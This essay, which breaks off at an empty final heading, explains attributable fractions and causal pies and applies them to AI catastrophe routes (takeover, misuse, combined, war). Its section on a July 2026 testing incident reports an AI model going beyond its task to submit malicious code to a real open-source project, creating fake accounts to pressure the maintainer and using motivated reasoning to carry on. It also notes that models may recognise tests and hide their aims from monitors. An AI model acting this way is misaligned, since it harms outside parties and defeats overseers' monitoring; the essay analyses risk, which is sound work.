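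Krieger traces this example to the epidemiologist Brian MacMahon, who used it in 1968. It also shows why a large share for one cause is a poor guide to what can be done about another. A special diet is the standard way to prevent the disability, but someone who knew only that it was 100% genetic might conclude that changing anyone's diet was pointless.

The sum also depends on which causes we list. Clarice Weinberg and Dmitri Zaykin, whom Krieger quotes, point out that 100% of prostate cancer is due to chance, because only people who happened to inherit a Y chromosome get it. Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, notes that being older than 15 could be said to account for 100% of breast cancer. Adding a necessary cause to the list raises the sum by 100 percentage points, even though we learn nothing new about the other causes.

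If the shares of two causes add up to more than 100%, some cases must have needed both. The sum counts those cases twice and every other case at most once, so the share of cases that needed both is at least the excess over 100%. If misalignment accounts for 60% of the risk of an AI catastrophe and misuse for 50%, at least 10% of the risk requires both, provided that neither ever prevents a catastrophe. The figure could be as high as 50%, because every catastrophe that needs misuse might also need misalignment.

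A sum of exactly 100% doesn't show that the causes work separately. Pearce and Greenland imagine a group of two people, both with two exposures. One of them would fall ill from either exposure alone, and the other falls ill only from the combination. Removing one exposure saves only the second person, so each exposure's share is 50% and the sum is 100%. The sum would also be 100% if one exposure had made the first person ill and the other exposure had made the second person ill, with no interaction at all. (Sums can also fall well below the joint fraction when many cases resemble the first person's.)

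The condition that no factor is ever protective also matters. Pearce and Greenland recount the epidemiologist Olli Miettinen's example of drugs that make the blood dangerously acidic or dangerously alkaline. Each can kill some patients, but a careful combination might be harmless. Taking the acidifying drug away from patients on both would prevent some deaths and cause others. The drug's attributable fraction reflects only the net change, so the shares would add up to less than the average number of but-for causes per death.

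### Tables that total 100%

Epidemiologists have known this for decades, but tables of causes still tend to total about 100%. Krieger's main example is *The Causes of Cancer*, a report that Richard Doll and Richard Peto wrote for the US government in 1981. Their best estimates attributed 35% of cancer deaths to diet, 30% to tobacco, perhaps 10% to infection and smaller shares to other causes. The estimates added up to 97%, excluding a row for unknown causes.

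Doll and Peto knew that this total was meaningless. They wrote that they would ignore the problem and hoped that "no one will fall into the trap of adding together proportions" that overlap. According to Krieger, people added them anyway. When Peto published almost the same table in 1985, he added a line giving the total as "200 or more". He explained in a footnote that a cancer may have two or more causes and that the estimates added up to about 100% only by coincidence.

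Some later writers divided the causes of health into parts that had to total 100%. County Health Rankings, an American website, gives 40% to social and economic factors, 30% to health behaviours, 20% to clinical care and 10% to the physical environment. But if unemployment leads someone to start smoking and the smoking gives them lung cancer, both social factors and behaviour are but-for causes of that cancer. Because the weights have to total 100%, they can't count this case in full under both causes.

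Another way to reach 100% is to mistake shares of the variation in risk for shares of the cases caused. In 2015 Cristian Tomasetti and Bert Vogelstein found a correlation of 0.81 between a tissue's cancer risk and the number of times its stem cells divide. Squaring this gives about 0.65, so they wrote that cell division could explain 65% of the differences in cancer risk between tissues. They concluded that only a third of the variation was due to the environment or heredity, and many people understood them to mean that two thirds of cancers were due to bad luck.

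Weinberg and Zaykin replied with a thought experiment. Suppose a new carcinogen doubled the rate of every cancer in the study across the whole US population. Half of all cases would then be due to the carcinogen. But the correlation would not change, because every tissue's risk would have risen by the same factor, and cell division would still "explain" 65% of the variation. The 65% is therefore not a share of cases, and subtracting it from 100% does not give the share due to everything else.

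The biologist Lancelot Hogben had made a similar point in 1933 with a story about a besieged city. The food has no vitamins, and a million children are growing up stunted. Only a biochemist has a private supply of vitamins, and his four children grow normally. Vitamins explain far less than 1% of the variation in the children's weight, because nearly all of them are equally deprived. A government that relied on this figure would conclude that better food would make little difference, although the lack of vitamins accounts for practically all the stunting.

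Krieger blames such errors on the old habit of treating nature and nurture as rivals, so that more of one must mean less of the other. This may be part of the explanation, though Doll and Peto were fully aware of the problem when they made their table. The shares add up to more than 100% only if cases have more than one listed but-for cause on average, so Krieger overstates the point when she writes that the shares must exceed 100% if different causes produce an outcome. In the invented country above, two causes produce lung cancer and many people have one or both, but the shares add up to 83%.

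A related mistake is to subtract known causes from 100% and call the remainder unknown. Levine describes writers who noted that the main risk factors for breast cancer account for about 25% of cases and concluded that the causes of the other 75% were not understood. But many of the cases in the 25% may also have required an undiscovered factor. Levine also cites the statistician Oscar Kempthorne, who argued in 1978 that dividing causality among factors that act together is meaningless.

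Alexander Rowe, Kenneth Powell and Dana Flanders took a more practical view in *Why population attributable fractions can sum to more than one* (2004). They explained that each factor's fraction assumes that factor is removed first. The fractions for smoking and asbestos therefore describe two scenarios that can't both happen, and it is generally illogical to add them. The sum can still be read as a count of but-for causes, but not as the percentage of cases that can be prevented.

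For people who want shares that do add up, there are sequential attributable fractions, which Columbia Public Health's *Adjusted Attributable Fractions* credits to Geir Egil Eide and Olaf Gefeller. We remove the factors one after another and give each factor only the further cases that its removal prevents. The shares must then total the joint fraction, but they depend on the order:

| Order of removal | Smoking's share | Asbestos's share | Total |
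|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking first | 30/35 = 86% | 4/35 = 11% | 97% |
| Asbestos first | 9/35 = 26% | 25/35 = 71% | 97% |
| Average of both orders | 19.5/35 = 56% | 14.5/35 = 41% | 97% |

With two factors, the average gives each of them half of the 21 cases that needed both. Ten factors can be removed in more than 3.6 million different orders, all of which go into the average. Columbia Public Health cites a comparison that judged the average the most plausible method, but adds that no statistical test can choose between the methods. The average is a convention for sharing out credit. Removing smoking would prevent 86% of cases if asbestos is still there and 26% if asbestos has already gone, so the 56% that the average gives smoking is not the share of cases that removing it would prevent.

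### Weighing whole pies

Other epidemiologists regard sums above 100% as a defect to be fixed. Chen and Lee (2018), in *Attributing diseases to multiple pathways*, write of such a sum: "Clearly, this makes no sense". One remedy is the causal-pie weight, which *Weighing the Causal Pies in Case-Control Studies* (2010) describes. It gives a share to each class of causal pies instead of to each component. In the first example, there are four classes:

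| Class of pies | Cases | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Neither smoking nor asbestos | 1 | 3% |
| Asbestos but not smoking | 4 | 11% |
| Smoking but not asbestos | 9 | 26% |
| Both | 21 | 60% |

These weights total 100% because every case falls into exactly one class. The components' shares can total more because one pie can contain several components. Similarly, if we sort the pupils in a school into those who play only the piano, only the violin, both or neither, the four percentages must total 100%. But the percentage who play the piano and the percentage who play the violin can add up to more than 100%, because pupils who play both are counted twice.

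The weights and the single shares present the same information in two ways. Smoking's attributable fraction is the total weight of the pies that contain it, 26% + 60% = 86%, and asbestos's is 11% + 60% = 71%. The weights show how much the two causes overlap, but smoking's share is still 86%. Anyone who wants to know what would happen without smoking has to add its two weights together again.

Two of Chen and Lee's own results add up to more than 100%, a kind of total they say makes no sense. They extend the method to cases where an exposure causes disease partly through an intermediate step, as when smoking causes a stroke by raising blood pressure. In their example, they divide the cases among six pathways, and the six shares total 100%. They then calculate what two interventions would achieve. Removing the exposure would block four of the pathways and prevent 62.8% of cases. Stopping the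 intermediate step from causing disease would also block four, three of them the same, and prevent 42.4%. These two figures add up to 105.2%, although both interventions together would prevent only 65.2% of cases.

Calculating weights for pies also requires stronger assumptions than calculating single shares. Chen and Lee assume that neither the exposure nor the intermediate step ever protects anyone. Without that assumption, they would have to estimate 12 classes of pies from data that can determine only six quantities. They also assume that two pies are never completed at the same moment in the same person. In the version of the first example where 4 people would fall ill from either exposure alone, each of them has two complete pies when they have both exposures. To decide where to count them, we would have to know which pie was completed first, and we can't work that out from the four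 risks.

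## Which combinations of causes could bring about an AI catastrophe?

There are no cases of AI catastrophe, so its causal pies have to come from argument, whereas epidemiologists can check proposed pies for lung cancer against thousands of cases. We describe a route to catastrophe, work out what it needs, and look for evidence that those things exist or could exist.

### How to build the pies

Changing the threshold for a catastrophe can change the pies. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, counts "several million fatalities" as catastrophic, while Grey and Segerie's threshold is a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish three permanent outcomes: human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can't recover, and a loss of human influence over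 the future. The last could happen even if everyone stayed alive and well off. For the pies below, a catastrophe must either kill at least a tenth of humanity or permanently end human influence over the future.

Next we list everything that might belong to a route. For an AI takeover, a first list might include technical skill, the ability to plan, aims that conflict with ours, internet access, weak safeguards, consciousness and hatred of humans.

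Then we ask whether the route would fail without each item on the list if the others stayed in place. This rules out consciousness and hatred, because a system pursuing a badly specified goal could seize resources without feeling anything, which is Sienicki and Sienicki's central thesis. These two items are like the lampshade in Rothman and Greenland's example. It is also easy to count one fact twice. "The system could reach the internet" and "nobody had cut the system off from the internet" are the same condition, so only one belongs in the pie.

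Some items can share a slice. For instance, skill and planning can both go under "dangerous capability" if we don't need to ask what would happen without one of them. Splitting the slice later would not change which catastrophes occur or any other cause's attributable fraction.

Finally, we add a slice for whatever else the route needs. Epidemiologists label this slice U, but here U stands for malicious users, so we label the unlisted conditions Q₁, Q₂ and so on. Q₁ might include the world's dependence on computer networks, without which a takeover could be much harder.

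Five components are enough for four pies:

| Letter | Component cause | Present when |
|---|---|---|
| D | Dangerous capability | AI systems in use are able to do harm on the scale of the threshold |
| M | Misalignment | Such a system pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend |
| U | Malicious users | People try to use such a system to do catastrophic harm |
| S | Failed safeguards | Safeguards fall short of a standard that would stop a misaligned system without malicious users, and malicious users without a misaligned system |
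| W | War | AI developments bring about a major war |

S refers to a standard so that we can say before a catastrophe whether S is present. Without a standard, "the safeguards failed" would be true of every catastrophe simply because it happened. Using one letter for all safeguards is still a simplification. A company might be good at keeping out malicious users but bad at containing its own systems, and a finer model would give the two kinds of failure separate slices.

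### Four routes

| Route | Sufficient cause | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover | D + M + S + Q₁ | A capable, misaligned system seizes power, and the safeguards are too weak to stop it |
| Misuse | D + U + S + Q₂ | People use a capable system to do catastrophic harm, and the safeguards are too weak to stop them |
| Combined | D + M + U + Q₃ | Malicious users and a misaligned system together get past safeguards that would have stopped either alone |
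| War | D + W + Q₄ | AI developments bring about a war, and AI capabilities make it catastrophic |

If all the Q slices are in place, a catastrophe occurs if and only if this is true:

D and [(M and S) or (U and S) or (M and U) or W]

Leaving war aside, a catastrophe needs dangerous capability and any two of misalignment, malicious users and failed safeguards. If all four causes are present, the takeover, misuse and combined pies are all complete. Each pie needs all of its slices. Without malicious users, for example, the combined pie would contain only a misaligned system that safeguards can stop.

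**Takeover.** Some evidence for M comes from tests of current systems. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put eight recent AI models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. Six of the eight sometimes tried to deliver malicious code to people outside the exercise, without being told to. But the models were trying to complete a task they had been given. To take over, a system would have to pursue unintended aims on a vastly larger scale, against people trying to stop it.

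A developer can argue against each component of this pie separately, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) takes roughly this approach. The company argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (D) and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it does not know about (M), and that people or security measures are "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from such misalignment (S). However, the three arguments could fail together. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and a misaligned model that recognises tests could hide both its capabilities and its aims.

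**Misuse.** Chin's model of an attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons is close to this pie. Chin treats the AI's capability as the hazard because it also has good uses, such as medical research, and does harm when a malicious actor uses it to make and release a weapon. Chin classes this risk as intentional and coming from humans, so M is not one of the causes.

When Chin was writing in September 2025, D was the weakest slice, because no one had credibly claimed that an AI model had suggested a previously unknown way to make a biological weapon. AI might still help an attacker carry out a known method more efficiently. But if the attacker would have succeeded without AI, D is redundant, and the resulting catastrophe doesn't count as an AI catastrophe.

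Whether M belongs in this pie depends on how it is defined. Under the broad definition that Bengio and colleagues use, a system that helps someone attack the public is misaligned because it acts against society's values. Under the narrower definition in the table, the same system is not misaligned, because it does what its user intended. Misalignment might also protect against misuse, since a system with its own aims may be a poor tool for an attacker. In that case, some misuse pies would contain the absence of M, and the causes' shares would no longer add up in the simple way described for causes that never protect.

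The **combined** pie is the most speculative. The argument for it is that safeguards against one danger often rely on the other being absent. A company may count on a model to refuse dangerous requests, which works only if the model behaves as intended. It may also count on its staff to report strange behaviour by a model, which works only if none of them wants the model to succeed. Chin cites the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", in which minor failures in a complex system interact in unforeseen ways and cause a disaster.

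However, this pie requires safeguards strong enough to stop either takeover or misuse alone but too weak to stop both together. With weaker safeguards, either danger would cause a catastrophe on its own, and with stronger ones, even the two together would not.

**War.** Nuclear deterrence depends on each side believing that enough of its weapons would survive a first strike for it to retaliate. AI that could find hidden missile submarines might undermine that belief. In this route, D makes the war catastrophic, and may also help start it if one state attacks because it fears a rival's lead in AI. This can happen without any misaligned system, and even if all the governments involved want to avoid a catastrophe. If a government deliberately uses AI to cause one, the route is misuse.

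This pie is difficult because a war can kill a tenth of humanity without AI. Suppose two states went to war over the supply of AI chips and the fighting turned nuclear through ordinary escalation. AI developments would have caused the war, but D would not have been needed for the catastrophe. The model leaves out such wars, which is partly why D is in all four pies.

It also leaves out systems that cause catastrophic harm by mistake, and a gradual loss of human control through many small decisions to hand authority to machines. Each would need its own pie.

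The meaning of D also varies slightly between pies. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people can do severe harm with systems that have little autonomy, whereas a takeover requires a system that can act for long periods without human direction. A limit on autonomy could therefore remove D from the takeover pie but leave it in the misuse pie.

### Earlier ways of breaking down the risk

The best-known breakdown is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which Joseph Carlsmith published in 2021 while working for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. It covers only one route to catastrophe, which is close to the takeover pie. Carlsmith listed six conditions and estimated the probability of each by 2070, assuming the earlier ones held.

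| Condition | Probability | Closest slice |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that plan and understand strategy | 65% | D |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | D |
| It is much harder to build aligned systems than misaligned ones that people would still want to deploy | 40% | M |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | M |
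| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | S |
| This loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | The outcome |

Carlsmith's probabilities for the six conditions multiply to about 5%. He raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in May 2022. AI agents now plan and carry out long tasks, so his 65% for the first condition looks low.

The multiplication is legitimate because each probability is conditional on the earlier steps. For the takeover pie, the same rule is:

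P(pie complete) = P(D) × P(M, given D) × P(S, given D and M) × P(Q₁, given D, M and S)

Estimating the four probabilities independently and multiplying them would be a mistake. A company in a hurry may neglect both alignment and safeguards, so S is probably more likely when M is present.

Another reason to delete redundant conditions is that they can make a catastrophe seem less likely than it is. For example, Carlsmith's third condition, that aligned systems would be much harder to build than misaligned ones, isn't needed, because developers could carelessly deploy misaligned systems even if aligned ones were only slightly harder to build. Without that condition, the other five figures multiply to 13%. This overstates the effect of removing it, since Carlsmith would presumably have given lower figures for the later steps if he hadn't assumed that alignment was so hard.

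If every condition on such a list is necessary for the route, each has an attributable fraction of 100% within that route, even though Carlsmith gave some a probability of 80% and others 40%. Those probabilities measure how likely each condition is to hold, not how much of the risk depends on it.

Chin covers six risks, including sudden and gradual loss of control, cyberattacks and geopolitical risk, and maps pathways as flowcharts from a hazard to an event and then to its consequences. A flowchart shows the order of events, which a pie leaves out, so several flowcharts can correspond to one pie. For example, malicious users might look for a capable system, or they might already have access to a harmless one when an update makes it dangerous. Chin also uses a standard definition of a "risk source", something that can give rise to risk "alone or in combination", which is close to Rothman's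 idea of a component cause.

Sienicki and Sienicki describe "distinct but interacting pathways", among them misalignment, harmful human use, organisational failure and competitive deployment. They decline to combine these in a single equation or to estimate a probability of extinction. They think multiplying capability, autonomy, access and other factors would hide the differences between mechanisms. The four pies partly avoid this problem because each route has its own list of conditions, but the letters they share can still hide differences, as D does.

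For many routes, Sienicki and Sienicki sketch a chain in which a hazard spreads, intervention fails, and a civilisation-scale catastrophe follows. If recovery also fails, the outcome is permanent. To cover only permanent outcomes, the misuse and war pies would need another slice for the failure of recovery. Recovery could be hard to prevent, because human populations are widely dispersed and live in different circumstances, so even an unprecedented disaster might leave survivors who could rebuild.

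They also describe a "capability–control gap", the difference between what AI systems can do and what people can do to monitor, limit and stop them. There is no agreed way to measure either side of the gap, and a widening gap doesn't prove that control has become inadequate. But the idea helps show how two of the slices are linked. Safeguards that meet the standard for today's systems may not meet it for more capable ones, so progress in AI can bring about S as well as D, even if nobody weakens the safeguards.

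### The attack of July 2026

One recorded case had much the same structure as the takeover pie, on a very small scale. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing how well AI models could hack. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, each model worked through many steps by itself to find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. AISI had deliberately given the models access to the open internet, partly to let them download tools. It had also switched off their cyber classifiers, filters that AI companies use to block dangerous behaviour.

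AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, a model took action against real people or organisations. Nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs of Claude Mythos 5, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also reports. In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

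The outcome here is an attempted attack on real outsiders. Nobody had asked for one, so U was absent. Internet access was necessary, because the model could not have reached anyone outside without it, but the access need not have been deliberate. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three earlier incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems after a configuration error had connected the models to the internet.

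The choice of model also mattered. Järviniemi and colleagues gave all eight models the same simulated scenarios and examined the written reasoning of those that stopped short of an attack.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
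| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

The two models at 0% seem to have been missing different slices. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it met or expected practical obstacles, so it may have lacked the capability. Opus 5.5 mostly stopped because an attack would have been harmful or outside the task, which suggests that M was absent. But the newer Claude models were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement is real.

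Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether Mythos 5 carried out the original attack because it lacked information. It had described the people it was targeting as "personas", as though they were part of the exercise. The researchers replayed the run from just before the attack, with simulated responses in place of the internet. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every replay, even with all 16 edits.

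The missing information was therefore not a but-for cause in these replays, though a false belief may have been. The researchers changed what the model had read, but in some replays its reasoning still described the maintainer as simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning" because the model's bad arguments always supported the conclusion that let it carry on.

When the researchers kept the 16 edits and added a section to the summary explicitly telling the model not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 replays. In that setting, the absence of a ban had an attributable fraction of 22/25, or 88%. A ban might have had a different effect in the original run, because AISI would have put it in the instructions at the start rather than in a summary written halfway through.

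Task difficulty is a more complicated case. In a number of runs, an error in the instructions led the model to conclude that it could solve the exercise only by going beyond its limits. AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks probably encourage such behaviour. But in some runs the model took unauthorised action even though it had what it needed to solve the exercise properly. The error was therefore not necessary for unauthorised action, though it may have helped complete a sufficient set of causes in some runs.

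Other conditions are only suspected:

- **The missing classifiers.** They might have blocked the attack, even though companies designed them to stop human misuse. But Järviniemi and colleagues also ran every model without them, so their experiments can't show what difference the classifiers would have made.
- **Weak monitoring.** AISI says that monitoring built for the exercise could have flagged or blocked the attack sooner. However, Anthropic found that one of its own monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in a separate incident, because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable.
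- **The model's training.** Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that it rewarded reasoning that helped to complete tasks, whether or not the reasoning was sound. They describe their evidence as relatively indirect, because they lacked information about how Anthropic trained the model.

Labelling the model's contribution M is also debatable. AISI (2026) defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits people have given it, and Mythos 5 plainly did not. Shah and colleagues' definition requires the system to cause harm knowingly. AISI could not establish when the model understood that its actions were real, so under that definition the attack might count as a mistake.

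The internet was open and the classifiers were off in all 43 runs of Mythos 5, but the model took unauthorised action in only nine. Something else that varied between runs must have completed the pie in those nine, perhaps the error in the instructions, the obstacles the model happened to meet, or chance. It belongs in the Q slice until someone identifies it.

If the outcome is instead that malicious code gets into the project, the pie was never complete, because the maintainer's review kept the code out. AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable model.

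## What does it mean to say that misalignment or misuse accounts for a share of the risk?

The four pies show which combinations of causes would be enough to cause an AI catastrophe, but not how likely each combination is. There are no past cases to count, so we have to use possible futures, each weighted by how likely somebody thinks it is.

### Futures in place of cases

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) distinguish two meanings of "probability" in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, their review of existential risk estimates. To a frequentist, a probability comes from how often something happened in past observations. To a Bayesian, it is a person's degree of belief, or credence, which they update as evidence comes in. Richard Doll's figure of 83% for smoking and lung cancer rests on counts of deaths, whereas a figure of 60% for misalignment and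 AI catastrophe can only express a credence.

To estimate misalignment's share of the risk, someone would consider the ways the coming decades might go and assign each a probability. For each future with a catastrophe, they would ask whether the catastrophe would still have happened without misalignment. If futures where it would not have happened make up 60% of the total probability of catastrophe, the attributable fraction is 60%, assuming that misalignment never prevents a catastrophe. The figure therefore depends on a causal model as well as on the probabilities, and two people can disagree about either.

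Some critics think these credences are worth very little. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, contrast them with an insurer's estimate of a driver's risk, which is based on the accidents of similar drivers. They argue that human extinction caused by AI has no such reference class, and that we have no theory from which to calculate its probability. The estimates are therefore guesses, and they differ by orders of magnitude. People who use the same model may still disagree. Beard and colleagues mention two estimates of the risk of a pandemic from laboratory research on influenza that used the same simple model but differed by more than seven orders of magnitude.

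Shares avoid part of this objection, because the total probability of catastrophe cancels out. Someone who puts that probability at 20% and someone who puts it at 0.2% can both attribute 60% of the risk to misalignment. But the relative weights of the routes are still guesses, and nobody can ever score a forecaster on them. Even after a catastrophe, we would not see what would have happened without the misalignment. Shares are most useful for stating an opinion precisely enough that other people can see where they disagree with it.

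### The 100-futures example

This example uses invented numbers. It has 100 equally weighted futures in which an AI catastrophe, by the threshold used for the four pies, happens by the end of 2100. Dangerous capability (D) is present in all of them. We sort the futures by which pies are complete, using M for misalignment, U for malicious users, S for failed safeguards and W for war. All the Q slices are present, so any two of M, U and S are enough to complete a pie. The war futures contain none of M, U or S.

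| Complete pies | Futures | Prevented without M | Without U | Without S | Without D | Without W | Without M and U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover only (M and S) | 25 | 25 | 0 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Misuse only (U and S) | 15 | 0 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Combined only (M and U) | 35 | 35 | 35 | 0 | 35 | 0 | 35 |
| All three of these (M, U and S) | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| War only (W) | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
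| Total | 100 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 100 | 10 | 90 |

The attributable fractions are 60% for misalignment, 50% for malicious users, 40% for failed safeguards, 100% for dangerous capability and 10% for war. They add up to 260%, so the average future has 2.6 but-for causes among the five. Removing misalignment and malicious users together would prevent 90% of the catastrophes. That includes the 15 futures with M, U and S all present. Removing only M or only U would not prevent those, because the other two causes would still be enough.

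Rothman and Greenland recall a dispute from the 1970s in which people forgot that such shares overlap. Scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed that workplace exposures caused as much as 40% of cancer. Critics objected that the share must be far smaller because smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes already accounted for so much.

The fractions in the table are exact because we made up the model. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of Sherlock Holmes, who could put the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds because he had worked out that the man was searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel. A real forecaster knows much less about how future events come about, and a different causal model can change a share even if every event stays the same.

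In the 35 combined futures, malicious users and a misaligned system get past the safeguards together. A second forecaster might agree about everything that happens in these futures but think that the malicious users would have got past the safeguards by themselves. On that view, these 35 catastrophes would have happened without the misalignment, so removing it would prevent only the 25 in which the takeover pie alone is complete. Misalignment's fraction falls from 60% to 25%, although the two forecasters expect the same events with the same probabilities.

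### Three readings of "accounts for"

The 60% is a **removal share**, or attributable fraction, which is the share of catastrophes that would not happen without misalignment. But someone who says that misalignment accounts for part of the risk may mean something else.

They may mean an **involvement share**, the share of futures in which misalignment belongs to a complete pie. In the example this is 75%, because it includes the 15 futures with M, U and S all present. Clark Glymour's *Psychological and Normative Theories of Causal Power and the Probabilities of Causes* (2013) helps explain the gap between the two figures. It shows that in a simple model with independent causes, the attributable fraction equals the probability that one cause alone produced the effect, excluding cases in which other causes would also have produced it.

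Or they may mean a **label share**. An analyst gives each future exactly one label and reports the percentage of futures with each label. Suppose the labels are misalignment, misuse and war. The 25 takeover futures go under misalignment, the 15 misuse futures under misuse and the 10 war futures under war. The other 50 futures involve both misalignment and malicious users, so the analyst has to decide which label to give them.

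| | M | U | S | D | W | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal share | 60% | 50% | 40% | 100% | 10% | 260% |
| Involvement share | 75% | 65% | 55% | 100% | 10% | 305% |
| Label share | 25% to 75% | 15% to 65% | no label | no label | 10% | 100% |

Misalignment's share can therefore be anywhere from 25% to 75%, depending on how the same futures are labelled. If "failed safeguards" were also a label, the takeover futures could be assigned to it, and misalignment's share could fall to zero.

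Grey and Segerie sort AI risks by who or what bears "primary responsibility". In their scheme, misuse begins with people who intend harm, while misalignment causes harm despite good human intentions. If we apply this literally, we count every future with malicious users as misuse, so misuse gets 65% and misalignment gets 25%. Grey and Segerie chose the scheme to explain the risks, and they warn that the categories overlap. The scheme works well for organising a discussion, but its percentages would be little help in deciding what to prevent.

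Dividing the risk into different categories would produce different percentages. Chin finds the categories in overviews of catastrophic AI risk "fairly subjective". One overview uses misalignment, single points of failure and overreliance. Another uses misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and a third uses decisive and accumulative risks.

The choice of label may also depend on what the analyst takes for granted, which Mackie calls the causal field. Rothman and Greenland describe a strain of fowl that develops yellow legs only if it eats yellow corn. A farmer who keeps several strains and feeds them all yellow corn sees yellow legs in only one strain and concludes that the trait is genetic. Another farmer keeps only the susceptible strain, feeds some birds yellow corn and others white, and concludes that the trait comes from the diet. On both farms, as with phenylketonuria,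 the genes and the diet each have a removal share of 100%. Similarly, an analyst who assumes that somebody will always try to misuse AI may label a combined future "misalignment", because the misaligned system distinguishes it from the futures that turn out well. An analyst who assumes that some systems will always be misaligned may label the same future "misuse".

The rule used to divide a risk among its causes can greatly change the share each cause gets. *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses lung cancer rates among men in the Norwegian county of Telemark who were exposed to smoking, asbestos, both or neither. The rates were 0.12% with neither exposure, 0.67% with asbestos only, 0.95% with smoking only and 4.51% with both. Among men with both exposures, the removal shares are therefore 85% for smoking and 79%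 for asbestos. The paper then tries four rules that make the shares of smoking, asbestos and background factors total 100%. Smoking's share is about 33%, 41%, 52% or 62%, depending on the rule.

The rule that gives 52% divides a cancer equally between smoking and asbestos if both played an active part. It always gives the same result as averaging the two orders of removal. The rule that gives 41% deliberately assigns more responsibility to asbestos, on the view that negligent exposure at work is more blameworthy than smoking. It assigns asbestos a fifth of the responsibility even for cancers that would have occurred without any asbestos. We can't tell from the data which rule is right, and Luo and colleagues leave that question to people who know the particular case. Splitting each case is more refined than giving it a single label, but it also depends on a choice about blame.

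People who agree on removal shares may still calculate them over different sets of catastrophes. Glymour uses figures on childhood leukaemia in southern Utah, where some children were exposed to more fallout from the Nevada nuclear tests than others. High exposure accounts for about 24% of all 46 deaths, but about 38% of the 30 deaths among highly exposed children. Likewise, 75 of the 100 invented catastrophes involve a misaligned system, and misalignment is a but-for cause of 60 of the 100. Someone who finds that a catastrophe involved a misaligned system should therefore put the probability that misalignment was a but-for cause at 60/75, or 80%.

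### What happens when malicious users become rarer

A factor's share also depends on how common the factors it interacts with are, as we saw with smoking and asbestos. Suppose governments deterred malicious users, so that U disappeared from four-fifths of the futures that contain it, whatever else was present. Misalignment would be as common as before, but its share of the risk would change.

Without malicious users, the misuse and combined futures each contain only one of M, U and S, so no catastrophe occurs in them. The futures that had all three still contain M and S, so they become takeovers.

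| Complete pies | Original example | U gone from four-fifths | U gone from all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover only | 25 | 37 | 40 |
| Misuse only | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| Combined only | 35 | 7 | 0 |
| All three of these | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| War only | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| All catastrophes | 100 | 60 | 50 |
| Prevented by removing M | 60 | 44 | 40 |
| Misalignment's share | 60% | 73% | 80% |

Misalignment's share rises from 60% to 73% because the total number of catastrophes has fallen faster than the number that depend on misalignment. Removing misalignment would now prevent 44 catastrophes instead of 60. It can therefore be true that misalignment accounts for a growing share of the risk even when the world has become much safer and alignment is no worse.

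Sienicki and Sienicki describe a similar effect for recovery. If a policy mainly prevents catastrophes from which civilisation could have recovered, the catastrophes that remain are worse on average, even though the total risk has fallen.

The same change in U can also reduce misalignment's share. If safeguards meet the standard in every future, the takeover and misuse pies are never complete. The combined pie is then complete in 50 futures, the original 35 plus the 15 that used to have all three causes. Adding the 10 war futures makes 60 catastrophes, and misalignment accounts for 50 of them, or 83%. If malicious users then disappear from four-fifths of the futures that contain them, 10 combined futures and 10 war futures remain, and misalignment's share falls to 50%.

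In the original example, misalignment could do harm in combination with either failed safeguards or malicious users. Once the safeguards hold, it can do harm only in combination with malicious users. To predict how a new policy will affect a cause's share, we therefore need to know which pies contain the cause and how common their other slices are. It also helps to give the total probability, because a share can rise while the danger falls.

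### Would better data settle the shares?

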